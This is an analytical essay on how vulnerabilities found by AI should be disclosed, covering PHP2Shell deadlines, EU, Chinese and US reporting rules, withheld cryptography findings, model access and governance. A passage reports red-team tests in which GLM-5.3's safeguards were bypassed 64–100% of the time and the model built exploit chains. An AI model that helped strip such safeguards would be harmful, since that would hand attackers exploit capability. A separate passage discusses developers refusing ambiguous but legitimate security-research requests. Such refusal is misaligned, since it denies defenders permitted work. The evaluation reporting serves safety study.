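Some maintainers think the secrecy is no longer worth it. In a message quoted in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026), Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could find a flaw that turned up in AI-assisted research, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. In a message that Peisach (2026) quotes on the kernel mailing list, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule that every AI-found security bug be made public. The kernel's guide takes much the same position but asks reporters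 not to publish the test that triggers the bug.

Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks confidentiality matters much less now that maintainers and attackers can run similar models. He had thought curl's month-long suspension of vulnerability reports was excessive, but found he could no longer argue against it. Another maintainer, Frederik Braun, replied that some reports still deserve special treatment. Valsorda agreed, giving as examples reports of extremely severe flaws and reports from highly trusted finders.

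GNOME, which makes a widely used Linux desktop, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports made from 1 August 2026. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* explains that GNOME's maintainers usually either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or miss the deadline. The project considered publishing suspected AI reports immediately but decided against it. It applies the same deadline to every report because reporters rarely disclose their use of AI and reports made without it have become unusual (GNOME, 2026).

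The developer Sebastian Pipping hoped other projects wouldn't copy GNOME's 30-day deadline. He didn't want one himself, particularly when several reports arrive at nearly the same time. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that GNOME wasn't claiming that it fixed most flaws within 30 days, only that very little happened in the following 60.

GNOME's reasoning is sound for GNOME, where the extra two months seem to have led to few fixes, but it is weaker for a project working steadily through a queue. If ten reports arrive together and each needs four days of one maintainer's time, they will take 40 days, so the last three will miss a 30-day deadline even without delays. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace before sending many reports is meant to prevent this. Project Zero has announced nothing similar, although it now sends reports in batches.

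### The PHP flaw under the new rules

The first PHP2Shell flaw is a useful test because its dates are public. Calif and OpenAI reported it on 11 August 2026, and PHP released the patch 71 days later, on 21 October. OpenAI's policy has no deadline. Under the other policies, the details would have come out on these dates:

| Rule | Publication date | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90 days | 9 November | 19 days after |
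| Project Zero, 60 days | 10 October | 11 days before |
| Anthropic, 30 days plus a 14-day extension | 24 September | 27 days before |
| Project Zero or Anthropic, 30 days | 10 September | 41 days before |

Unless an exception were made, any disclosure deadline shorter than 90 days would have exposed most of the world's websites to a flaw that PHP couldn't yet fix.

Anthropic would almost certainly have made an exception. Its policy allows more time when a fix is exceptionally complex, as this one was. Anthropic might also have counted PHP as software that is hard to deploy. It could then have agreed a date with the developers and held back full technical details until about 20 November.

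Whether Project Zero would extend a deadline is harder to predict. Silvanovich mentions exceptions only when discussing hardware, citing the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. However, Google's older record shows extended deadlines for ten of 2,103 reports, some of them about software. Apple, for example, had 145 days to fix one flaw in its operating systems. A flaw in PHP would have a good case for similar treatment, but PHP's developers couldn't have counted on it when they started work.

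The seven-day limit for flaws under attack wouldn't have changed much. The first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws was on 17 October, so even a finder who learned of the attempt that day would have waited until 24 October to disclose them, three days after the patch.

A shorter deadline probably wouldn't have produced the patch sooner either, because the developers were already working on it full time. At most, it could have forced an early warning with temporary protections, such as turning off certain features. Project Zero encourages vendors to prepare such measures. For PHP, though, attackers would also have learned where to look from a list of features to turn off, weeks before there was a patch.

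## What governments are told about unfixed flaws

OpenAI and its partners seem to have warned governments about the PHP flaws voluntarily. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell in the European Union have had to tell the authorities within a day of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products, even if no patch exists. China's rules also cover flaws that nobody has attacked. The United States has no general reporting requirement of this kind, but it has a process for deciding whether its own agencies may keep a flaw secret.

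### The EU duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Article 14, reprinted in Prighter's *Obligations of economic operators*, requires a manufacturer to report any actively exploited vulnerability it becomes aware of in its product. The manufacturer files the report once, on a platform run by the EU agency ENISA, and it goes simultaneously to ENISA and to a CSIRT, a national team that responds to security incidents.

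According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if reliable evidence shows that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. The manufacturer must then send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available. A company without a base in the EU must also report, to the national team of the country where its authorised representative, importer or distributor handles most of its products or, failing that, where most of its users live.

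Suppose a model finds libtile's missing width check in the phone maker's photo app. A security firm confirms it and builds an image that takes over a test phone. Although the flaw is critical, the phone maker has nothing to report, because only the firm has used the attack, and only on its own phone. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a flaw that a company finds and patches before anyone exploits it is handled through the company's normal process.

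Suppose the phone maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that someone has used such an image to take over a customer's phone. It owes an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the patch comes out on 21 December, the final report is due by 4 January. The earlier AI finding doesn't change these dates, though it should make Thursday's notification much easier to write. The browser maker's obligations are less clear, because its browser contains the same mistake but it has seen no attack on it. ENISA refers companies that share a component to separate guidance from the European Commission.

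Libtile's volunteers have no reporting duty. The Act has a separate category for open-source software stewards, which Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines as legal persons, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. The PHP Foundation probably fits that description, but a few people who maintain a library in the evenings don't. Stewards need a documented cybersecurity policy that, among other things, encourages developers to report flaws voluntarily. Their own duty to report exploited flaws starts on 11 December 2027, and only to the extent that they take part in developing the product. (TNW wrote in August as though it would start this September.)

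The duty is therefore light for a company that receives AI findings. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the flaws it traced to Anthropic, so a company could have hundreds of serious flaws waiting to be fixed and not have to report any of them. The AI company that found them doesn't have to report them either, because it didn't make the product.

The reporting clock starts when a manufacturer learns of an attack. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, notes that manufacturers don't have to search their old products, but that a customer complaint or a news story can make them aware of an attack. It adds that the duty to report continues after a company stops supporting a product. A company that has a model read its server logs as well as its source code may discover attacks it would otherwise have missed. Each one could require a report, which gives a badly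 run company a small reason not to look.

### China's 48-hour rule and the US equities process

Since September 2021, China's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* have required makers of hardware and software to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The report must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. The ministry's platform passes the information to a police information centre and to China's national incident-response team.

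A Chinese phone maker that received the libtile finding on a Monday would have to describe it to the ministry by Wednesday, probably weeks before a patch. The same regulations forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's own provider. The phone maker could presumably still write to libtile's maintainers abroad, but it could not warn the foreign browser maker. After a large AI audit, companies covered by the rule would have to give the government detailed descriptions of many unfixed flaws.

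The US process instead starts when an agency already knows of a flaw, and determines whether the government will tell the vendor or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying or other operations, according to the White House explanation summarised in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017). The "equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. A flaw qualifies for the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The agency submits a description, a list of vulnerable products and a recommendation.

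The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified American systems, acts as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The White House published the charter after critics alleged that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld.

This process places no duty on AI companies or software vendors, but they should consider it before telling an American agency about a flaw. An earlier version of the policy, the US government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), expressly covered flaws that the private sector had disclosed to the government. The 2017 charter refers more generally to flaws the government "obtains knowledge of". Telling the maintainers first protects a company fairly well, because a flaw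 with a patch on the way is of little use to a spy agency.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Manufacturers | Makers of network products | Agencies that know of a flaw |
| Which flaws | Those attackers have used | Any in the maker's products | New and not publicly known |
| Time limit | 24 hours, then 72 | Two days | None for companies |
| Unexploited AI finding | No report | Report | No report, but an agency that hears of it may have to decide whether to disclose it |

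Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the American process must change because of the coming flood of AI-found flaws. Officials who weigh each flaw separately can't do so for thousands a month. The flood also weakens the case for keeping any particular flaw secret, since a rival with a similar model may soon find it.

### What early notice can protect, and what it can expose

The phone maker knows about attacks on its phones, but it has no list of the hospitals and power companies that depend on libtile. A national team that hears early can warn them, suggest a feature to switch off, and notice when reports from three vendors point to the same component. The EU system is meant to do this across borders. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the first team to receive a report must share it without delay with teams in every other member state where the product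 is available.

Sharing these reports so widely creates a valuable target. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the result as a constantly updated registry of Europe's most dangerous unfixed weaknesses. If ENISA and one team in each of 27 countries each had a 1% chance of leaking, the invented figure used earlier for PHP, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. The law partly addresses this risk by letting the team that first receives a report delay passing it on in "particularly exceptional circumstances". If the manufacturer claims such circumstances in its 72-hour notification, ENISA at first receives only part of the report.

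Governments may also exploit the flaws they learn about. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* suggested that China's rule had probably contributed to a rise in the use of previously unknown flaws by hackers based there. Microsoft inferred this from timing, but the rule clearly gives the state the opportunity to exploit such flaws. The American charter openly allows offensive use.

The EU's narrower reporting duty limits both dangers. By the time a manufacturer has to report a flaw, at least one attacker already knows about it, so a leak does less additional harm, and a spy agency gains less because defenders are already looking for the flaw. Neither is true of a flaw that an AI has just found. If the authorities wanted early notice of those flaws too, a short warning that named the product and a protective step would give infrastructure operators most of the benefit without explaining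 how to carry out the attack. In a later phase, ENISA's platform will accept voluntary reports of any vulnerability from anyone, and AI companies will then have to decide how much detail to include.

### Public bodies with access to the models

A government that can run the models itself doesn't have to wait for a report to learn about flaws. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes US government tests of Mythos that found flaws in the government's own secret systems. An agency in that position is much like a bank or browser maker with its own code to repair. But American officials also have a say in who else can use the models, since they take part in Anthropic's reviews and issued an order suspending access to Mythos 5.

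European bodies have depended more on the company and on Washington. ENISA and NATO reportedly have access to Mythos. TNW writes that Europe's access "took a standoff to arrange" but doesn't give the terms. Access matters to ENISA because the reporting law covers only flaws that attackers have already used. To learn about others, ENISA has to search for them itself or rely on what companies volunteer.

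### The withheld cryptography findings

In late 2026 AI companies told the US government about flaws in cryptography that no software maintainer could fix. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves that a website or software update is genuine. On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

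The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) lists eight companies that supported the call: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also urged a faster switch. The companies and agencies that supported the advice may not all have seen the findings.

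Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the US government, and then consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic published on 30 November. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

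Some people outside the two companies know more. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Cloudflare was briefed and that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume the problem extends to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most of today's web encryption. Soghoian understands that others who know the details have had to promise secrecy. NIST, the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, issued a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. NIST said it was confident in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ones.

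Everyone else looked for clues in the NSA's guidance, which told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods not approved for government use, including some common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken these methods. Filippo Valsorda nevertheless inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers may call a method broken even when an attack is far from practical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

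If Valsorda is right, skilled attackers could tell from the guidance roughly where to look, much as they could from the leaked CVE numbers for PHP. The guidance was probably still worth publishing, because operators can't replace a method unless somebody tells them which one. But the vagueness had drawbacks. The announcement caused a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, and Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will bring down important systems by rushing an upgrade that needs years of planning and testing.

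### Why a patch is not enough

Libtile's flaw is a missing check, and correcting one line fixes it. With a weakness in the mathematics, a program can follow the standard perfectly and still be insecure. For example, a browser and a bank's server agree on a secret key using a problem that should take an attacker impossibly long to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, both have to move to a different problem, and the bank can't drop the old method until its customers' browsers and phones support the new one. Some devices have the old method built into their chips. The NSA warns that buying equipment without the new protections could mean costly hardware replacement later.

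Changing the encryption method also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it when they can. If a hospital upgrades in 2027, that won't protect a medical record it sent in 2026, which could still be sensitive in 2040.

The official timetable was set for a slower threat. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order in June gave agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. For systems that can't be upgraded immediately, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant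 encryption*, concludes that, in the longer term, organisations should be able to change algorithms quickly, since any of them may turn out to be weak.

Coordinated disclosure offers no good way to handle such a flaw. Nobody maintains an elliptic curve the way PHP's developers maintain PHP, and a 90-day deadline would have expired long before the world's browsers, servers and bank cards had changed. Somebody still has to decide when to disclose the flaw, and in this case the US government took a large part in that decision.

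### A first look for the NSA

The NSA may want a permanent role. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, says the agency has shared proposed rules with AI companies. The rules would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses in algorithms, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and could not establish whether the agency intends these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

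The same sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause dated from October, so if it followed the company's report of the weaknesses, the government knew of them at least a month before the public announcement. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies say they are strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models to stop them helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, which is consistent with some restriction.

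Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in this field because its interest in encryption is so strong. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. Clearances would also shut out many foreign cryptographers, some of whom could lose access to their own results.

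Giving the government a first look at the findings is easier to justify than a pause. Only a government can order its agencies to change their encryption, and it can't plan for a weakness it hasn't heard of. But the NSA would learn of weaknesses it could use to read other people's messages, and it also runs the secretariat of the process that decides whether to disclose them. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew of these weaknesses, but nobody without access to classified information can tell. Showing NIST the findings at the same time would at least inform an agency whose job is to make encryption stronger.

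### Researchers without a safe harbour

American states have also taken an interest in AI and hacking, but their laws concern the companies that build the models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states, four of which are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills generally require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of them makes security researchers liable for anything or includes a safe harbour, which is a provision that protects authorised, good-faith research done with the help of an AI model.

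The danger to researchers is indirect, and Disclose.io labels it an inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, such as one for help sorting scan results. Michigan's bill covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", regardless of whether the system's owner gave permission. California's law and several like it cover only conduct without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a test directed by a person but might include a scanning agent that runs overnight unattended.

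Read literally, these laws do not apply to ordinary research, because they cover only disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io replies that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. That is plausible, but AI companies were refusing requests for attack tools before anyone drafted these bills, and it would be hard to tell how many more requests they refuse because of the laws.

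Connecticut's wording is the best of the ten because it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". An authorised test is therefore not part of the risk a developer must plan for, but the developer may still refuse to help with it. A safe harbour could forbid treating such a test as misuse. The developer would still need a way to check that the tester had permission, and an independent researcher testing someone else's open-source library may have no client or contract to show.

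## Who should decide on access to models and findings

An AI company that runs an audit programme can choose who uses the model, know about flaws that nobody has fixed, and decide when other people hear of them. In April 2026 Anthropic held all three powers over much of Project Glasswing, which makes them easy to confuse. But a different party can hold each one, and a rule about one does not settle the other two.

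In May, Anthropic let its partners decide whom to tell about their findings, but it kept choosing the partners itself. In OSS Scanner, maintainers decide what to fix, but Anthropic still knows about every reported flaw, and its terms require secrecy until there is a fix. OpenAI gave more people access to its models than Anthropic did, but that didn't settle who should be told about the PHP flaws. PHP's developers set the release date, and OpenAI and its partners chose which governments to warn.

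A company can also learn of unfixed flaws through a model it doesn't control. An Anthropic researcher spent a day testing GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a popular browser. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the work took less than an hour of the researcher's own attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, modify and run it on their own machines, so Anthropic had no say in who else could use it to look for such flaws.

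The company does not always decide who gets access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the US order of June 2026 as restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to citizens. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, one day later.

### A head start for some or access for everyone

The best argument for restricted access is that some organisations can protect far more people than others. If the browser maker fixes libtile's missing check, all of its users get the fix with their next update. A hospital that finds the same flaw has to wait for the vendor to repair its scan viewer. Giving the model to a few hundred vendors, some months before attackers have anything like it, could therefore do more good than giving it to the same number of hospitals. Wider access also creates more accounts that someone might steal. Anthropic never presented the restriction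 as permanent. It said in April that it aimed to let users deploy such models safely at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

But the hospital faces the same attackers as the browser maker, and many of its weaknesses are its own, such as a badly configured server or a booking program that a contractor wrote ten years ago. No large vendor will look for those. Small countries can lose out too. When Anthropic chose new members in June, it estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on the power grid or tax system of a country of five million could never affect that many.

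OpenAI argues for wider access, but its government partners are also mostly in rich countries. In June, it listed access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and described a growing partnership with Britain. Formal entry requirements may widen the gap, because a security-testing firm in a small, poor market is less likely to have a recognised accreditation or staff with expensive certificates, even if its staff are skilled.

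Access to a model wouldn't by itself help everyone who lacks it. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. A project like that, or a hospital with one overworked IT manager, may benefit more from a tested patch than from access to the model. Supplying patches makes unequal access less unfair, but somebody still has to choose which projects get engineers' help.

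### How quickly open-weight models caught up

Both arguments depend on what attackers can already do. In June, Anthropic guessed that other developers would need 6 to 12 months to build comparable models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on the model, says that comparable models "have now arrived".

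Anthropic had GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview try to build complete attacks on a known bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 harder tasks involving open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and the earlier GLM-5.2 in none.

The two models differ much more in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's restrictions costs about $1,200.

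Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so its report needs outside support, and two other assessments provide some. The Reuters report *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the US standards agency NIST also considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks and puts it about four months behind leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

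The security firm Irregular found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with an Anthropic model from April, and the American companies had since improved their models. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks.

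The four-month gap had already appeared with GLM-5.2. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, made the same comparison for narrow cyber tasks, though it also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5, which is seven months older.

A four-month lead has some value, but not much. It covers one 90-day disclosure period and another month for users to install the patch. In late August, when the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches for the open-source flaws the company had reported. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 flaws by the end of July, but nobody outside the project knows how many they had fixed. Judging by the public record, defenders used the head start mostly to find flaws. Restricting each new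 model would give them another few months, but that would help only if they fixed flaws faster.

The spread of open-weight models strengthens the case for broad access up to a point. If an attacker can use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 for a task, refusing the same task to a hospital's security staff mainly hurts the hospital. The capabilities of the best open-weight model could therefore set a minimum for what AI companies allow with only light checks. Above that level, vetting still keeps attackers from capabilities they can't get from an open-weight model. Companies shouldn't apply the minimum automatically, though, because GLM-5.3 is less convenient than a closed model. It has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs about 320 gigabytes of memory to load. Few small hospitals or casual criminals have a machine like that, although both could rent one.

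It is still unclear how much harm open-weight models have done. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. Three weeks later he returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures that included PHP2Shell. The wave is weak evidence against open models, since Calif found its PHP flaw with one of OpenAI's closed models. The lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence in their favour, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its maker.

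Z.ai followed Glasswing in giving selected partners its model first. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable models. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks, while PHP's developers needed ten weeks to fix one flaw. Government testers may have even less time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

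Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), thinks the main argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, not anything to do with hacking. Open weights do stop a few companies from deciding who can use the models, but they also remove the means of enforcing disclosure rules. Anthropic can expel a member who misuses a finding, which isn't possible when someone finds the flaw with a downloaded model.

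### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI sell protection against a danger that their own models demonstrate. This gives them a reason to describe the danger in terms that suit their products, even though it is real. In June, OpenAI wrote that "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone", which is true. OpenAI introduced an update to its Codex Security plugin in the same announcement. The plugin can take findings from other companies' scanners, bug bounties and advisories and write patches for them, so demand for it grows with the number of unfixed findings, whoever produces them.

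The companies also publish their own success figures. Anthropic deserves some credit, since VulnCheck and KIberblick could criticise its results only because its dashboard is so detailed. OpenAI's count of 500,000 automatically confirmed fixes gives outsiders much less to examine. But Anthropic decides which candidates its six security firms review, and it presumably pays them.

A random sample would remedy this with little work. An outside auditor could pick 200 of the roughly 28,400 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported, and have reviewers of its own choosing check them. If 90% were real, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The checks would take ten days at the rate Anthropic's firms managed in the autumn, which was 20 reviews a day. The auditor could publish the share that were real without naming any project.

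Early access raises a different conflict, because it helps some companies against their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners. Their rivals SentinelOne, Fortinet and Check Point were not on the public list, though they may have been among the 40 unnamed participants. A security company that can say it already uses Mythos has an advantage in sales as well as in defence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft benefit both as launch partners and as sellers, because participants can pay to use Mythos Preview through each company's cloud services.

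OpenAI's partner programme gives this advantage to more companies. In June it listed 28 security and consulting companies, including Wiz and the five security companies just named. Both outside firms that reported the PHP flaws, Calif and Wiz, therefore had a connection to OpenAI, although it is unclear whether Wiz used OpenAI's models to find them. If it did, its report is weaker evidence of how easily people without ties to OpenAI could find the same flaws.

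The closest Anthropic has come to answering complaints about favouritism is to say that it will share what it learns so that "the whole industry can benefit". OpenAI can point to its commitment to wider access. Some safeguards exist. Anthropic has published its entry rules since October, its ledger makes findings harder to alter afterwards, and CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber for OpenAI before their release. But none of these lets a rejected applicant appeal to anyone outside the company, or shows whether the applicant's competitors got in.

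The critics have commercial interests too. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run such models.

### Four possible decision-makers

In April, Anthropic suggested that "an independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and public organisations might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. It did not name the body's members or specify its budget or powers, and it described the body's job only as continuing "these large-scale cybersecurity projects". That could mean choosing who uses the models, coordinating disclosure, or only writing advice. Anthropic had separately promised to work with security organisations on recommendations for disclosure and patching.

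Each AI company could keep control, the companies could form a group, or an existing coordinator such as CERT/CC could take on more of the work. The answers below are partly guesses because only the first and last of these arrangements exist.

| Who decides | Who pays | Who is liable | Who can audit it | What a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The company | The company, within limits set by its own contracts | People it admits, plus anyone using its public records | Its unfixed findings and some members' conversations |
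| Industry group | Member companies | Members, if they agree to be | Members, and outsiders if the rules allow it | Findings that rivals have pooled |
| Independent body | Undecided | The body, which would need insurance or legal protection | Whoever its founding rules name | Anything it insists on holding |
| CERT/CC | Largely the US government | Unclear, since embargoes are informal | Mainly its sponsors | The cases it coordinates |

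It makes sense for AI companies to run the accounts day to day because they can act fastest. If someone steals an account, the company can close it within minutes, which no committee could do as well. The companies' liability is a weaker reason to give them this role, since Anthropic caps its own at $1,000 for OSS Scanner.

An industry group could agree on common entry rules, so that an applicant whom one company rejects for good reason can't go to another. It could also remove duplicate reports, so that volunteers don't receive the same one from several companies. But its founders would write the entry rules for their own competitors. The rules would cover Z.ai's models only if Z.ai joined, and even then the group couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

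CERT/CC has the most experience and no scanner to sell, but its job is coordinating reports, and it has never had to decide which penetration-testing firms should get access to a powerful model. It might also struggle with the volume. By November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. Anthropic's policy sends unanswered reports to an outside coordinator, so even if only half of these qualified, Anthropic alone would hand over more than 700 cases.

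An independent body would be better placed to hear appeals and check the companies' figures, provided it had steady funding. If AI companies funded it voluntarily, they could threaten to stop. With government funding, intelligence agencies might expect to see the findings. A compulsory fee on every large AI company, set by a formula, would reduce both problems, but only a government could impose it.

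The body should hold as few secrets as possible. By November, 4,458 of the findings Anthropic had reported had no recorded patch, and about 4,000 more confirmed findings had not gone out through its security firms. If these were stored together with OpenAI's findings, a thief who copied them would have a better collection of flaws than most spy agencies. Overseers can also leak findings, as Moussouris worries extra finders might. An auditor could keep only the findings' fingerprints and dates, and inspect samples on the company's premises. Anyone who stole those records would learn how many flaws there were, but not what they were.

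### Records that tie a disclosure to a human decision

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a system, FedTrust-CVDv2, that keeps vulnerability details with the organisations that need them while sharing a record of who approved what. AI models can summarise evidence, suggest recipients and draft patches, but only a person can authorise a disclosure.

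Each finding has an evidence record with the exact version of the software, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the test for success and the results. The system computes a hash of this record, as Anthropic does for its ledger. A human approval then names that hash, the action, the recipients, the exact text to send and an expiry date. Before anything goes out, a program checks seven conditions:

Permit = I ∧ E ∧ V ∧ H ∧ B ∧ F ∧ C

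The symbol ∧ means "and", so failing any one condition blocks the action. The action requires eligible participants (I), evidence that is current and within scope (E), enough independent checking (V) and human authority (H). Every detail of the request must also match the approval (B). F covers the current state of the case and any withdrawn permissions, and C covers outside requirements, such as an authorised organisation assigning the CVE number.

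Suppose a reviewer approves sending a report on libtile's missing width check to the library's two maintainers, and a colleague then adds the phone maker as a recipient. The flaw and the evidence are the same, but the recipients no longer match those the reviewer approved, so B fails and someone has to approve the new list.

For the independent checks, the full test for checker *j* is

D*ⱼ* = V*ⱼ* ∧ ¬N*ⱼ* ∧ ¬F*ⱼ*

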